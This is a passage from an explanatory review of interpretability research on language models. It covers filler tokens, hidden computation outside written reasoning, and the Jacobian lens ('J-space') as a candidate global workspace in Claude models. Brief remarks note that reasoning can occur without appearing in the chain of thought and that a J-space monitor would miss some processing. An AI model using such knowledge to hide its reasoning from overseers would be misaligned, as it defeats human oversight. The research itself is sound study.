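Punctuation marks are plausible places for information about the preceding text, because a full stop has little meaning of its own and comes when a sentence is complete. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from the vector at a single token. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and small words such as "the", and worst from nouns. The models may not use this information, since the test only measured whether it could be recovered.

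*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) used interventions instead. In layers 7 to 11, GPT-2 still answered questions well when almost all vectors other than those at periods and question marks were set to zero. It performed very badly when only the punctuation vectors were set to zero. The first test shows that the punctuation positions contained enough information to answer the questions. The second is harder to interpret, because zero vectors could disrupt the model for reasons other than lost information.

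The pattern was much weaker in newer models. In a Gemma model, punctuation was sufficient in only three layers and was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. In a DeepSeek model, it was sufficient only in the first and last layers.

Training can also force a model to use summary positions. *SepLLM* (2024) describes a design in which each token can attend only to its neighbors, the first few tokens of the text, and separators such as commas and periods. Other information from an earlier segment can reach later tokens only through the keys and values of a separator. Ordinary training imposes no such limit, so a standard model can leave details at the positions where they first appeared.

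### Filler tokens

If positions can hold intermediate results, extra positions might help a model even when their tokens mean nothing. Researchers test this with filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in each column of digits, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 05, 75 and 30 qualify because both columns add up to 10. The network reached 100% accuracy with filler tokens but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

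The dots let the network split up the work. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs, and each dot can handle one pair. At the dot's position, one layer adds the two items, and the next checks for a third item that brings the total to zero. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

The network learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach it to do so. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common benchmarks when given filler.

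Some newer models benefit without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open-weight models and prevented them from writing out any reasoning:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers from two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Name a letter in a recalled word | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
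| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question didn't help, as the grid would predict, since those positions can't receive anything from the question.

With filler dots between the question and the answer, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 attended less to the question and more to the dots, which attended to the question. When the task was to add two recalled numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in late layers just before the answer. In wrong answers, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

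Brauer and colleagues also exchanged parts of the cache. In pairs of questions that added the same number to different recalled facts, they replaced the keys and values at 100 dots in one question with those from the other. The other question's answer rose from 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens. The dots therefore carried information that the model used, although the other answer became the output in only 13% of cases. In the task with two recalled numbers, exchanging only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of exchanging the whole row.

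The benefit of filler varies between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication, while Qwen3-235B improved on neither. Extra computation may not explain every gain. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, filler other than the numbers still helped when its positions could not attend to the question and so could not have processed it.

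Results on broader benchmarks also conflict. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no overall effect in frontier models, although repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models moderately. The clearest evidence for computation at filler positions therefore comes from tasks that researchers chose for their clear intermediate results.

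### Written reasoning as an outside store

Filler tokens, such as repeated dots, add positions but not layers. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer, and the limit on serial depth stays the same. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each token it adds depends on earlier results.

Pfau and colleagues explain the difference between filler and written reasoning using TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A transformer with added filler stays within this class, even if the amount of filler grows polynomially with the input's length. With a long enough written solution, it can solve problems outside the class. For example, a model can track a ball under one of several cups through a long series of swaps by writing down the ball's position after each swap and using it to work out the next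 one.

Brauer and colleagues compared filler dots with written reasoning on chains of equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as in a single pass, but were spread over the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. This was a visual comparison on one task, so it doesn't establish that the two methods always work differently.

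Writing a result down can also make it available to earlier layers. In the example above, a model identified John Lennon in too late a layer to look up his spouse. If it writes "John Lennon", the name is available from the first layer onward at the next positions, and the model can look up Yoko Ono there.

The written text contains much less information than the activations behind it, so the model can write out only some of its results. The keys and values at each written token also remain in the cache, so written reasoning provides extra positions, as filler tokens do, and some of its benefit may come from those positions.

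Written text has the advantage that a model can process it again from scratch. In DeLise and Cromelin's experiments, once the code's own entries had left the cache, the code could survive only if later keys and values happened to preserve it. A model that rewrote the code every few hundred tokens would always have a copy in the cache.

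## A candidate workspace: representations the model is ready to put into words

When a model writes down an intermediate result, later forward passes can use it from the first layer onward. But a model leaves many results unwritten. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, a model has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Under the workspace view from the first section, results like this pass through a small set of shared representations.

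To test that view, we need a definition of a workspace that a model could fail to meet. Here it means a set of representations that satisfies four conditions:

- Limited capacity: at any moment it holds only a small part of what the model represents.
- Many writers: many different components can put information into it.
- Many readers: many different computations use the same representation, so changing it changes all their results.
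- Selective use: some tasks depend on it, while others work without it.

The last two conditions concern use, so testing them takes interventions.

The idea of a workspace comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988 and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed into a theory about neurons. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) describes the theory, the brain has many specialized systems, or modules, that work in parallel and mostly independently. They share information through a workspace that can hold very little at once, so representations compete to enter it. All the modules can use a representation once it gets in. According to the theory, the representations in the workspace are the conscious ones. We can ask whether a language model has a part that works like this without deciding whether the theory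 is right about consciousness.

### Does the whole residual stream qualify?

The residual stream is an obvious candidate for the workspace, since every attention head and MLP block reads from it and writes to it. Butlin and colleagues turned global workspace theory into four conditions, each stronger than the last. First, the system needs modules that can work in parallel. Second, it needs a workspace with less capacity than the modules have together, and a mechanism that selects what enters. Third, the contents of the workspace must be available to all modules, including those that process the input. Fourth, the selection must depend on the system's current state, so that the system can use the workspace to query one module after another during a complex task.

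A single forward pass can't fully meet the third condition. Butlin and colleagues point out that this condition requires information to flow back from the workspace to the input modules, but information from layer 30 of a transformer can't reach layer 5 in the same pass. They examined transformer language models among other systems and concluded that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, although they saw no obvious barrier to building one. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) reports that several people had found no global workspace in standard language models.

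It is less clear whether the stream has limited capacity. In GPT-2 small, 46,080 component outputs share 768 dimensions, so the stream is much narrower than its combined inputs. But each component can read the entire vector, and nothing forces the model to select a few items for all components to share. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the case for treating the whole stream as a workspace is weak, because the stream is not a clear bottleneck and has no genuine recurrence or broadcast back to the modules.

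The residual stream also fails the condition of selective use. A component can affect later ones only through the stream, so every task depends on it. If we called the whole stream a workspace, the term would not distinguish the intermediate result "spider" from a record of how many characters the current line contains.

Part of the residual stream might still qualify as a workspace. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that attention heads compress information into subspaces that all later layers can read, though only within one forward pass. It is unclear whether some of these representations have a special role.

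### From a Jacobian to one direction per token

People can usually describe the information that they are conscious of. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic therefore looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the token now or later. For each layer, the method has three steps:

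1. Run the model on a text and compute how a small change to the vector at one token position in this layer would change the final vector at the same position or a later one. The answer is a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which resemble the model's training data. This gives one square matrix for the layer.
3. Multiply the unembedding by this matrix. Each row of the product is the J-lens vector for one token.

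In symbols, the matrix for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = the average, over prompts and positions t and t′ ≥ t, of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at position t in layer ℓ. The J-lens vectors are the rows of W_U·J_ℓ, where W_U is the unembedding. To read an activation h, the researchers compute softmax(W_U·norm(J_ℓ·h)) and list the tokens with the highest scores. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of the experiments, they stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.)

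The average separates a general readiness to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. In the prompt about spiders, a small change along the direction for "spider" might mainly raise the score for "8". Few other texts concern the number of legs a spider has, so this effect should nearly vanish in the average, while the effect on the word "spider" remains.

The three-dimensional example from the section on layers shows how the J-lens can differ from the logit lens. The unembedding takes the first coordinate as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Lyon". A later MLP unit reads the third coordinate, applies ReLU, and adds the result to the first coordinate. Raising the third coordinate by 0.01 raises the final score for "Paris" by 0.01 when the unit is on and has no effect on it when the unit is off. If the unit is on in half the texts, the J-lens vector for "Paris" is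 (1, 0, 0.5), and the one for "Lyon" is (0, 1, 0).

The J-lens therefore gives "Paris" a score of 1.5 and "Lyon" a score of 1 at the middle-layer vector (0, 1, 3). The logit lens gave them 0 and 1, and the model's final scores are 3 and 1. If the unit were on in only a quarter of the texts, the J-lens would give "Paris" 0.75 and wrongly favor "Lyon", as the logit lens did. The J-lens uses one approximate matrix for all prompts, while Golden's method needs new matrices for each prompt.

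### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so its J-lens vectors can span the whole stream. If they do, every activation is a linear combination of them, and the set of all such combinations doesn't distinguish any part of the stream from the rest.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at a time. They define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary, but it is usually 25 or less.

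The J-space is a union of cones rather than the linear subspace that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has the J-lens vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k is 1. The J-space is then two half-lines that meet at zero. It contains (3, 0) and (0, 2), but not their sum, (3, 2), which needs both vectors. It doesn't contain (−3, 0) either, because the weights can't be negative. With k = 25, the J-space is a union of 25-dimensional cones, one for each choice of 25 tokens.

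Every activation is the sum of a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. For the activation (3, 2), the component is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 2). In a real model, an algorithm approximates the component by adding J-lens vectors step by step.

The J-lens can show only single-token concepts. When a question depends on photosynthesis, for example, the best it can show is "phot". The researchers also tried a variant that covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, it averages the activations at the end of passages that lead up to the word, then adjusts for how activations vary in general. With this variant, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". The J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names couldn't do this. However,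 like the tuned lens, the variant sometimes shows the answer too early.

### Three lenses compared

The three lenses differ in what they apply to the activation before the unembedding. The logit lens applies the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. The tuned lens applies a trained matrix and offset, and the J-lens applies the average Jacobian. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, not to show the intermediate steps that lead to it.

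One of the researchers' prompts has the answer "red", which the model reaches by way of "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments in the lower part of the model. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, so these numbers are percentages of the model's depth.)

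The researchers then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-hop questions and larger for tasks such as arithmetic and poetry. The tuned lens came last. Since the team that designed the J-lens also chose the tests, the small leads are weak evidence that it is better. They also describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

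On two-hop questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the logit lens or tuned lens direction, even though the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. A lens that predicts the output well can therefore be a poor guide to the computation behind it.

The comparison also helps explain the tuned lens's success in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's learned matrix hardly differed from the identity, and almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset. The offset is the same for every input, so the tuned lens was mostly learning which tokens are common. This supports the earlier caution that a trained lens can succeed in early layers even if the model hasn't yet computed a prediction there.

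### Swapping an intermediate result

The appearance of "spider" in a list of tokens doesn't establish that the model uses the concept, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by swapping it for "ant". They measured how much of the activation lay along the J-lens vector for each word and exchanged the two amounts. If the vectors were perpendicular, amounts of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stayed the same. They did this at every token position and let the forward pass continue. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

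They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer became the one that fitted the new concept. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers and varied the layers where they intervened. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. This suggests the model uses "spider" before it computes "8".

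The same method works on plans. Sonnet 4.5 followed a line ending in "night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight" to complete a couplet. The J-lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

### Steps of a sum in order

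To complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model has to find 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, all three numbers were absent from the J-space in the first third of the layers and then rose together in the rankings. But they reached the top in the order of the calculation, with 21 at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

A separate intervention without the J-lens gave the same order. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between prompts where the first result was 21 and prompts where it was another number. Adding this difference to the stream changed the answer only around layer 71. The corresponding difference for 42 worked around layer 79, and the one for 49 only in the last few layers.

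Further swaps on Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model processes these numbers instead of just moving them towards the output. Replacing 21 with 63 greatly raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of "63" therefore depended on which step's result it replaced. The J-space also contained "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70.

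Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only the sum entering it. This fits the idea of a workspace that passes results between computations but doesn't perform all of them.

The steps come late in Opus 4.5. Csordás and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B hardly needed the vectors at the numbers in a calculation after about the model's midpoint. That is compatible with the late steps, because the intermediate results in Opus 4.5 appear at the last token, and heads could have copied the numbers there earlier. The late steps fit less well with their conclusion that the second half of a model mostly refines its prediction, but the Opus 4.5 result comes from a single sum in a different model.

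### Which part of the representation matters

A successful swap doesn't show that the J-space is special, because changing some other part of the activation might work just as well. The paper's most informative experiment compares the two parts.

For each intermediate concept, such as China, the researchers needed a representation that didn't depend on the J-lens. They collected prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations for these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split the resulting vector into its J-space component (k = 25) and the remainder. The J-space component typically explained only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance.

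They swapped each part separately in 90 two-hop questions:

| Part exchanged | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

The J-space component changed more than twice as many answers as the remainder, although it was much smaller. For the last row, the researchers held the concept's J-space contents at their values from the normal run, so the remainder couldn't change them in later layers. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared. This suggests the remainder had worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

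The 6% figure may understate what the remainder can do by itself. Because the researchers held the J-space contents fixed, later layers still received "China" after France was put into the remainder. If the model used both sources, the J-space could outweigh the remainder. The 6% is therefore consistent with either no separate route or one too weak to override the J-space.

A similar experiment tested what the model can report. When someone asks the model to think of a sport and name it, the J-lens shows "Soccer" just before the model answers, and swapping in "Rugby" changes the answer accordingly. Across fourteen categories, the researchers again split each concept's representation into a J-space component and a remainder, this time making the changes equal in size, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five. Swapping the J-space component put it there in 59% of trials,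 compared with 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves and 5% for the remainder. Swapping the remainder had no effect when the J-space was held fixed.

The researchers chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says, so an effect on its reports is less surprising than an effect on its reasoning. That choice doesn't guarantee that changing "China" to "France" will also change an answer about the country's currency. Most of the information about an intermediate concept lies outside the J-space, where a probe could find it, but the part that later layers use for the answer lies mostly inside.

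### One edit for many questions

If the J-space is a workspace, many computations should be able to use a single representation in it. In the test proposed in the first section, replacing a shared representation of France should change the answers about its currency, language and capital together. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran nearly this test by replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space, making the same change for every question. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

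An edit that changes all four of these answers correctly is much easier to explain if the computations share a representation of the country than if the model keeps a separate copy for each type of question. Anthropic goes further and argues that, with separate copies, the edit could have changed only one answer. This is too strong, since separate copies could overlap with the same J-lens vector.

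Results in the full experiment were less uniform. It used four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions and four items in each. Each question had twelve possible swaps, for a total of 192 trials. The correct answer for the new item became the model's first choice in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none for number words.

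Most of the failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the J-space. For number words, the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for these words may not match the directions the model uses for small numbers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so although it is good evidence that countries have a shared representation, it doesn't show that every kind of concept has one.

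### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Selective use requires that some tasks continue normally when the J-space contents change. To test this, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text didn't name, such as Spanish, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question. They then compared four kinds of task:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
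| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, nearly every answer in the first two tasks followed the swap, while answers in the last two hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all four tasks, so the model represented it in this form each time but used that representation only in the first two. A monitor that read only the J-space couldn't have identified which tasks used it.

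The swap covered only the question, so the model could still have gotten "Spanish" from the vectors at the passage. A second experiment avoided this problem by intervening at every position. It used the line-breaking task from the section on features, in which the model has to track the number of characters in a line. The researchers changed any count in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties.

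When Sonnet 4.5 continued the text, the J-lens readings contained no number words, and the swap didn't change where the line ended. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty token positions in one example, and the swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". They also asked for the first letter of the number, and the swap changed the answer from "F", for forty, to "S", for sixty, although the model never wrote the number. The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

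All three tasks require the character count, so the model must represent it somewhere each time. The count enters the J-space only when the model has to report it or use it in an unusual way. Breaking a line at the right place comes up constantly in training, and a dedicated mechanism can do it using the curve described earlier, without putting the count into verbal form.

Instructions can also put information into the J-space without changing the rest of the representation. The researchers told the model to imagine that JavaScript code was Python. The word "python" became much stronger in the J-space, but a Python-code probe that excluded the J-space component hardly responded, though it responded strongly to real Python code. They found the same difference for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. The model apparently represented the imagined property in the J-space while still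 representing the code as JavaScript elsewhere.

The role of a J-space representation can depend on the layer. In one test, a sentence implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The task was either to name that country or to name a different one. Deleting the J-lens vector for "France" in layers 38 to 54 left the model able to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to avoid naming it. In layers 75 to 92, the same deletion made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. The earlier representation therefore seems to help the model hold back the word, while the later one helps the model say it.

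### Deleting the J-space contents

The swaps changed one concept at a time. As a broader test, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ablated the J-space throughout a text. At each token position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and set the activation's component along each to zero. They did this over a short, medium or long range of layers, which they called light, medium and heavy ablation. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would interfere with its reasoning and not just prevent it from saying the answer.

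The fourteen tasks fell into three groups:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Score fell well below that of unablated Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Two-hop questions, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarization, writing sonnets |
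| Much smaller with written reasoning than without it | Grade-school math problems, in two versions |

Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero under heavy ablation. The result for math fits the previous section's account of written reasoning, in which a model that writes down its intermediate results has less need to hold them in its activations.

The researchers interpret these results as a division between automatic and flexible processing. Part of the pattern could also come from how the model has to answer, since tasks in the first group let it choose among a few options or copy words from the prompt, while those in the second require it to produce an answer itself. For example, the model still did well on knowledge questions when it could choose from a list, but it did badly on trivia questions without one. Anthropic's summary says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve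 the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the trivia result.

Long answers also give an ablated model many chances to go wrong, and one bad word can affect the rest of a summary or a sonnet. This can't explain the failures on two-hop questions, whose answers are short. For these questions, the ablation and swap results agree, and together they are strong evidence that the model needs the J-space to answer them.

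On ordinary text, ablation usually changed the predicted next token far less often than on two-hop questions. The predictions that did change tended to depend on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases the ablated model still wrote fluent text, but the text was generic.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task needs the J-space. They suggest that a model uses it to pass a result to whatever computation the context requires, and bypasses it when a practiced routine is enough. They also suggest defining an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, but this would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass it true by definition. To test the claim, we would need to classify tasks as automatic or not before running the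 ablation.

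## Is the candidate workspace separate from the rest of the stream?

The J-space's vectors can span the whole residual stream, and they share their coordinates with everything else the model represents, so the J-space can't occupy its own part of the stream. If it is separate, the difference must be in how the model uses these directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that the J-space has meaningful contents only in a middle band of layers, that it holds little at once, and that unusually many other components read and copy it. The measurements behind these claims vary in strength, and some would give much the same results without a workspace.

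### A band of layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues place the J-space's working range between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first compared the J-lens vectors of different layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when tokens with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other. By this measure, the layers formed an early block covering about a third of the model, a long middle block and a short final one.

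Several other statistics change at about the same depths. In the first third of the layers, the lens's scores look like noise, while in the middle a few tokens stand out. The top token there also tends to persist from one position to the next, as we would expect if it reflected the topic and not just the current word. In the last few layers, this persistence fades and the lens increasingly shows the token the model is about to produce.

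The boundaries are probably less sharp than they look. The researchers measured only 25 evenly spaced layers, which exaggerates any jump, and in some models the change was more gradual.

A bigger problem is that all these statistics come from the lens itself. The average Jacobian is a linear approximation to everything between a layer and the output, which for an early layer is most of the model. In the first third of the layers, the J-lens vectors lie close to a small subspace, so the lens would distinguish many words poorly there even if the model represented them clearly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect it.

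### Half one country, half another

They therefore ran a test that doesn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1 in each. At every layer, they measured how far the activation h(α) had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

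share = (h(α) − h(0))·(h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

A layer that preserved the mixture would give a share of 0.3 when α is 0.3. The early layers behaved roughly like this. From about layer 38, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. (As before, layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.)

An average share of 0.5 could mean either that each activation was ambiguous or that the model had settled on one country in half the sentences and the other country in the rest. To tell which, the researchers looked at individual sentences, using the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. In early layers, nearly all the shares were close to 0.5. By the middle of the band, most were close to 0 or 1, so the model had usually settled on one country.

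This is good evidence that the model's processing changes at around this depth, but weaker evidence that the change is entry into a workspace. The switch sharpened gradually, from about layer 21 to layer 42, both inside and outside the J-space. Settling on one country would also be useful for automatic tasks, since no country is halfway between Spain and Italy. About halfway through the model, though, the J-space component had settled on one country in most trials, while the remainder was still ambiguous in many. That fits a workspace whose contents guide the rest of the activation, but it doesn't show that the J-space component caused the remainder to settle.

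### How much it holds

To measure the J-space's capacity, the researchers approximated each activation by adding J-lens vectors one at a time until another vector improved the approximation less than random directions would. The median number of vectors was near zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the middle band. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained.

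Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas because some are closely related. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". To count ideas more directly, one experiment used lists of 80 words and checked at each comma how many of the words read so far were among the lens's top 25 tokens. For unrelated words, the count stayed at about six as the list went on. Six is a generous count because it includes words that reached the top 25 in any of the roughly 14 measured layers in the band. In a single layer, only one or two list words were present.

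When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The J-space seems to have held the category, which the lens could show only as its member words. These words remained as long as the list stayed in that category. When a list switched from animals to colors, most of the animal words disappeared after one color word.

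The lens measures which words the model is ready to output, and a list is less likely to continue with "whale" after "red". The animals might therefore disappear even if there were plenty of room for them alongside the new contents. Attention heads can also still retrieve the animal words from their original positions.

A better test of limited room gave the model two things to think about at once while it copied an unrelated sentence. When it had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals, the two shared tokens about as often as they would by chance. If one was in the lens's top 10 at a token, the other was too in 46% of cases, compared with 53% in a control that measured them in separate prompts. When the model had to think about a concept and work out 3² − 2, the concept and the answer shared a token in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in the control. The share of trials in which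 the answer appeared at all also fell from 95% to 72%.

So a calculation seems to compete with other contents, while two simple concepts don't. This is better evidence for a workspace with limited room than the figure of 25 vectors, because superposition works only when few features are active at once, so we should expect few active directions in many parts of the stream.

### How widely it is read

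Many components must also read from a workspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured how strongly MLP blocks respond to J-lens vectors. They fed a block a vector of length 1 in a chosen direction and divided the length of its output by the typical output length for random directions. For J-lens vectors, this ratio was about 1 before the middle band, rose to roughly 10 inside it, and fell again in the last layers. For the directions along which MLP units write, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout.

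The researchers describe this measure as approximate, since a real block never receives one direction by itself. It is also partly circular. The J-lens finds directions through their effects on later layers, and an MLP block that amplifies a direction will often increase those effects, so a large response is partly expected from how the lens works. The measure also doesn't show how many units respond.

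Another test counted how often the input weights of MLP units best matched features aligned with the J-space. The researchers used the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder, which don't depend on the J-lens. They ranked the features by how strongly each one concentrated on a few J-lens vectors, drew six equal groups from the ranking, and found the best-matching feature for each unit. If alignment with the J-space made no difference, each group would supply the best match for about 17% of units. At the peak, early in the band, the most aligned group supplied 42% and the least aligned 6%.

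The groups in between fell in order. This suggests that features differ by degree in how widely the model reads them, with no obvious boundary around the J-space. The alignment scores have a long tail, with most features scoring low and a few very high, and the number that count as part of the J-space depends on the threshold. With the researchers' threshold, and excluding features that mainly produce the next token, at most about 15% of all features counted. Many of the others tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

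### Heads that relay its contents

Attention heads would have to carry the J-space's contents from one token position to another. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for heads that do this by examining each head's matrix W_O·W_V, which determines what the head copies. Such a head should write a strong output when given a J-lens vector, and its output for the "France" vector should resemble that vector more than the vectors for other tokens. The researchers selected the top 1% of heads in the band by these two criteria.

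They repeated the search after randomly rotating all the J-lens vectors together, which preserved the angles between them. The best heads for the rotated vectors scored much lower, so the result depends on where the J-lens vectors point in this model, not just on the angles between them.

Removing the relay heads changed what the lens showed. In the most affected layers, 67% of the original top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25. When the researchers instead removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, 86% stayed. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions with the relay heads removed, compared with 2% with the random heads removed.

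The researchers had chosen these heads for their ability to copy J-lens vectors, so some loss was almost guaranteed. A test of the model's reports is more informative. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added a J-lens vector such as the one for "lightning" to the user's message, and asked what it noticed. The model named the implanted concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they removed the relay heads. Removing random heads had no such effect.

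The relay heads are therefore important for reporting something from an earlier position. But most of the J-lens's top tokens remained after these heads were removed, so the model must also fill the J-space in other ways. It could copy information in another form and convert it later, or recompute the same concept at each position.

### What averaging selects

The J-lens would produce a list of favored directions in any network, whether or not the network had a workspace. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions it favors. Let J be the average Jacobian and v a direction of length 1. Their account rests on the formula

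|J·v| = a(v)·ρ_τ(v)·ρ_c(v)

- a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small step along v has on the final vectors.
- ρ_τ(v) measures how steady this effect is across later token positions. It equals 1 if the effect is the same at every position and 0 if the effects cancel out.
- ρ_c(v) measures how consistent the effect is across contexts, on the same scale.

The direction with the largest product is the one that J amplifies most. Suppose three directions have steady effects across positions, so that ρ_τ = 1, and we average over two contexts:

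| Effect in context 1 | Effect in context 2 | a | ρ_c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The third direction has the strongest effect in each context, but its effects cancel in the average and the lens misses it completely.

The singular value decomposition of J lets us write a token's J-lens vector as a weighted sum of J's reading directions. A reading direction gets more weight if J amplifies it strongly and if the matching writing direction is close to the token's unembedding vector. J-lens vectors therefore tend to align with directions that have large, consistent effects.

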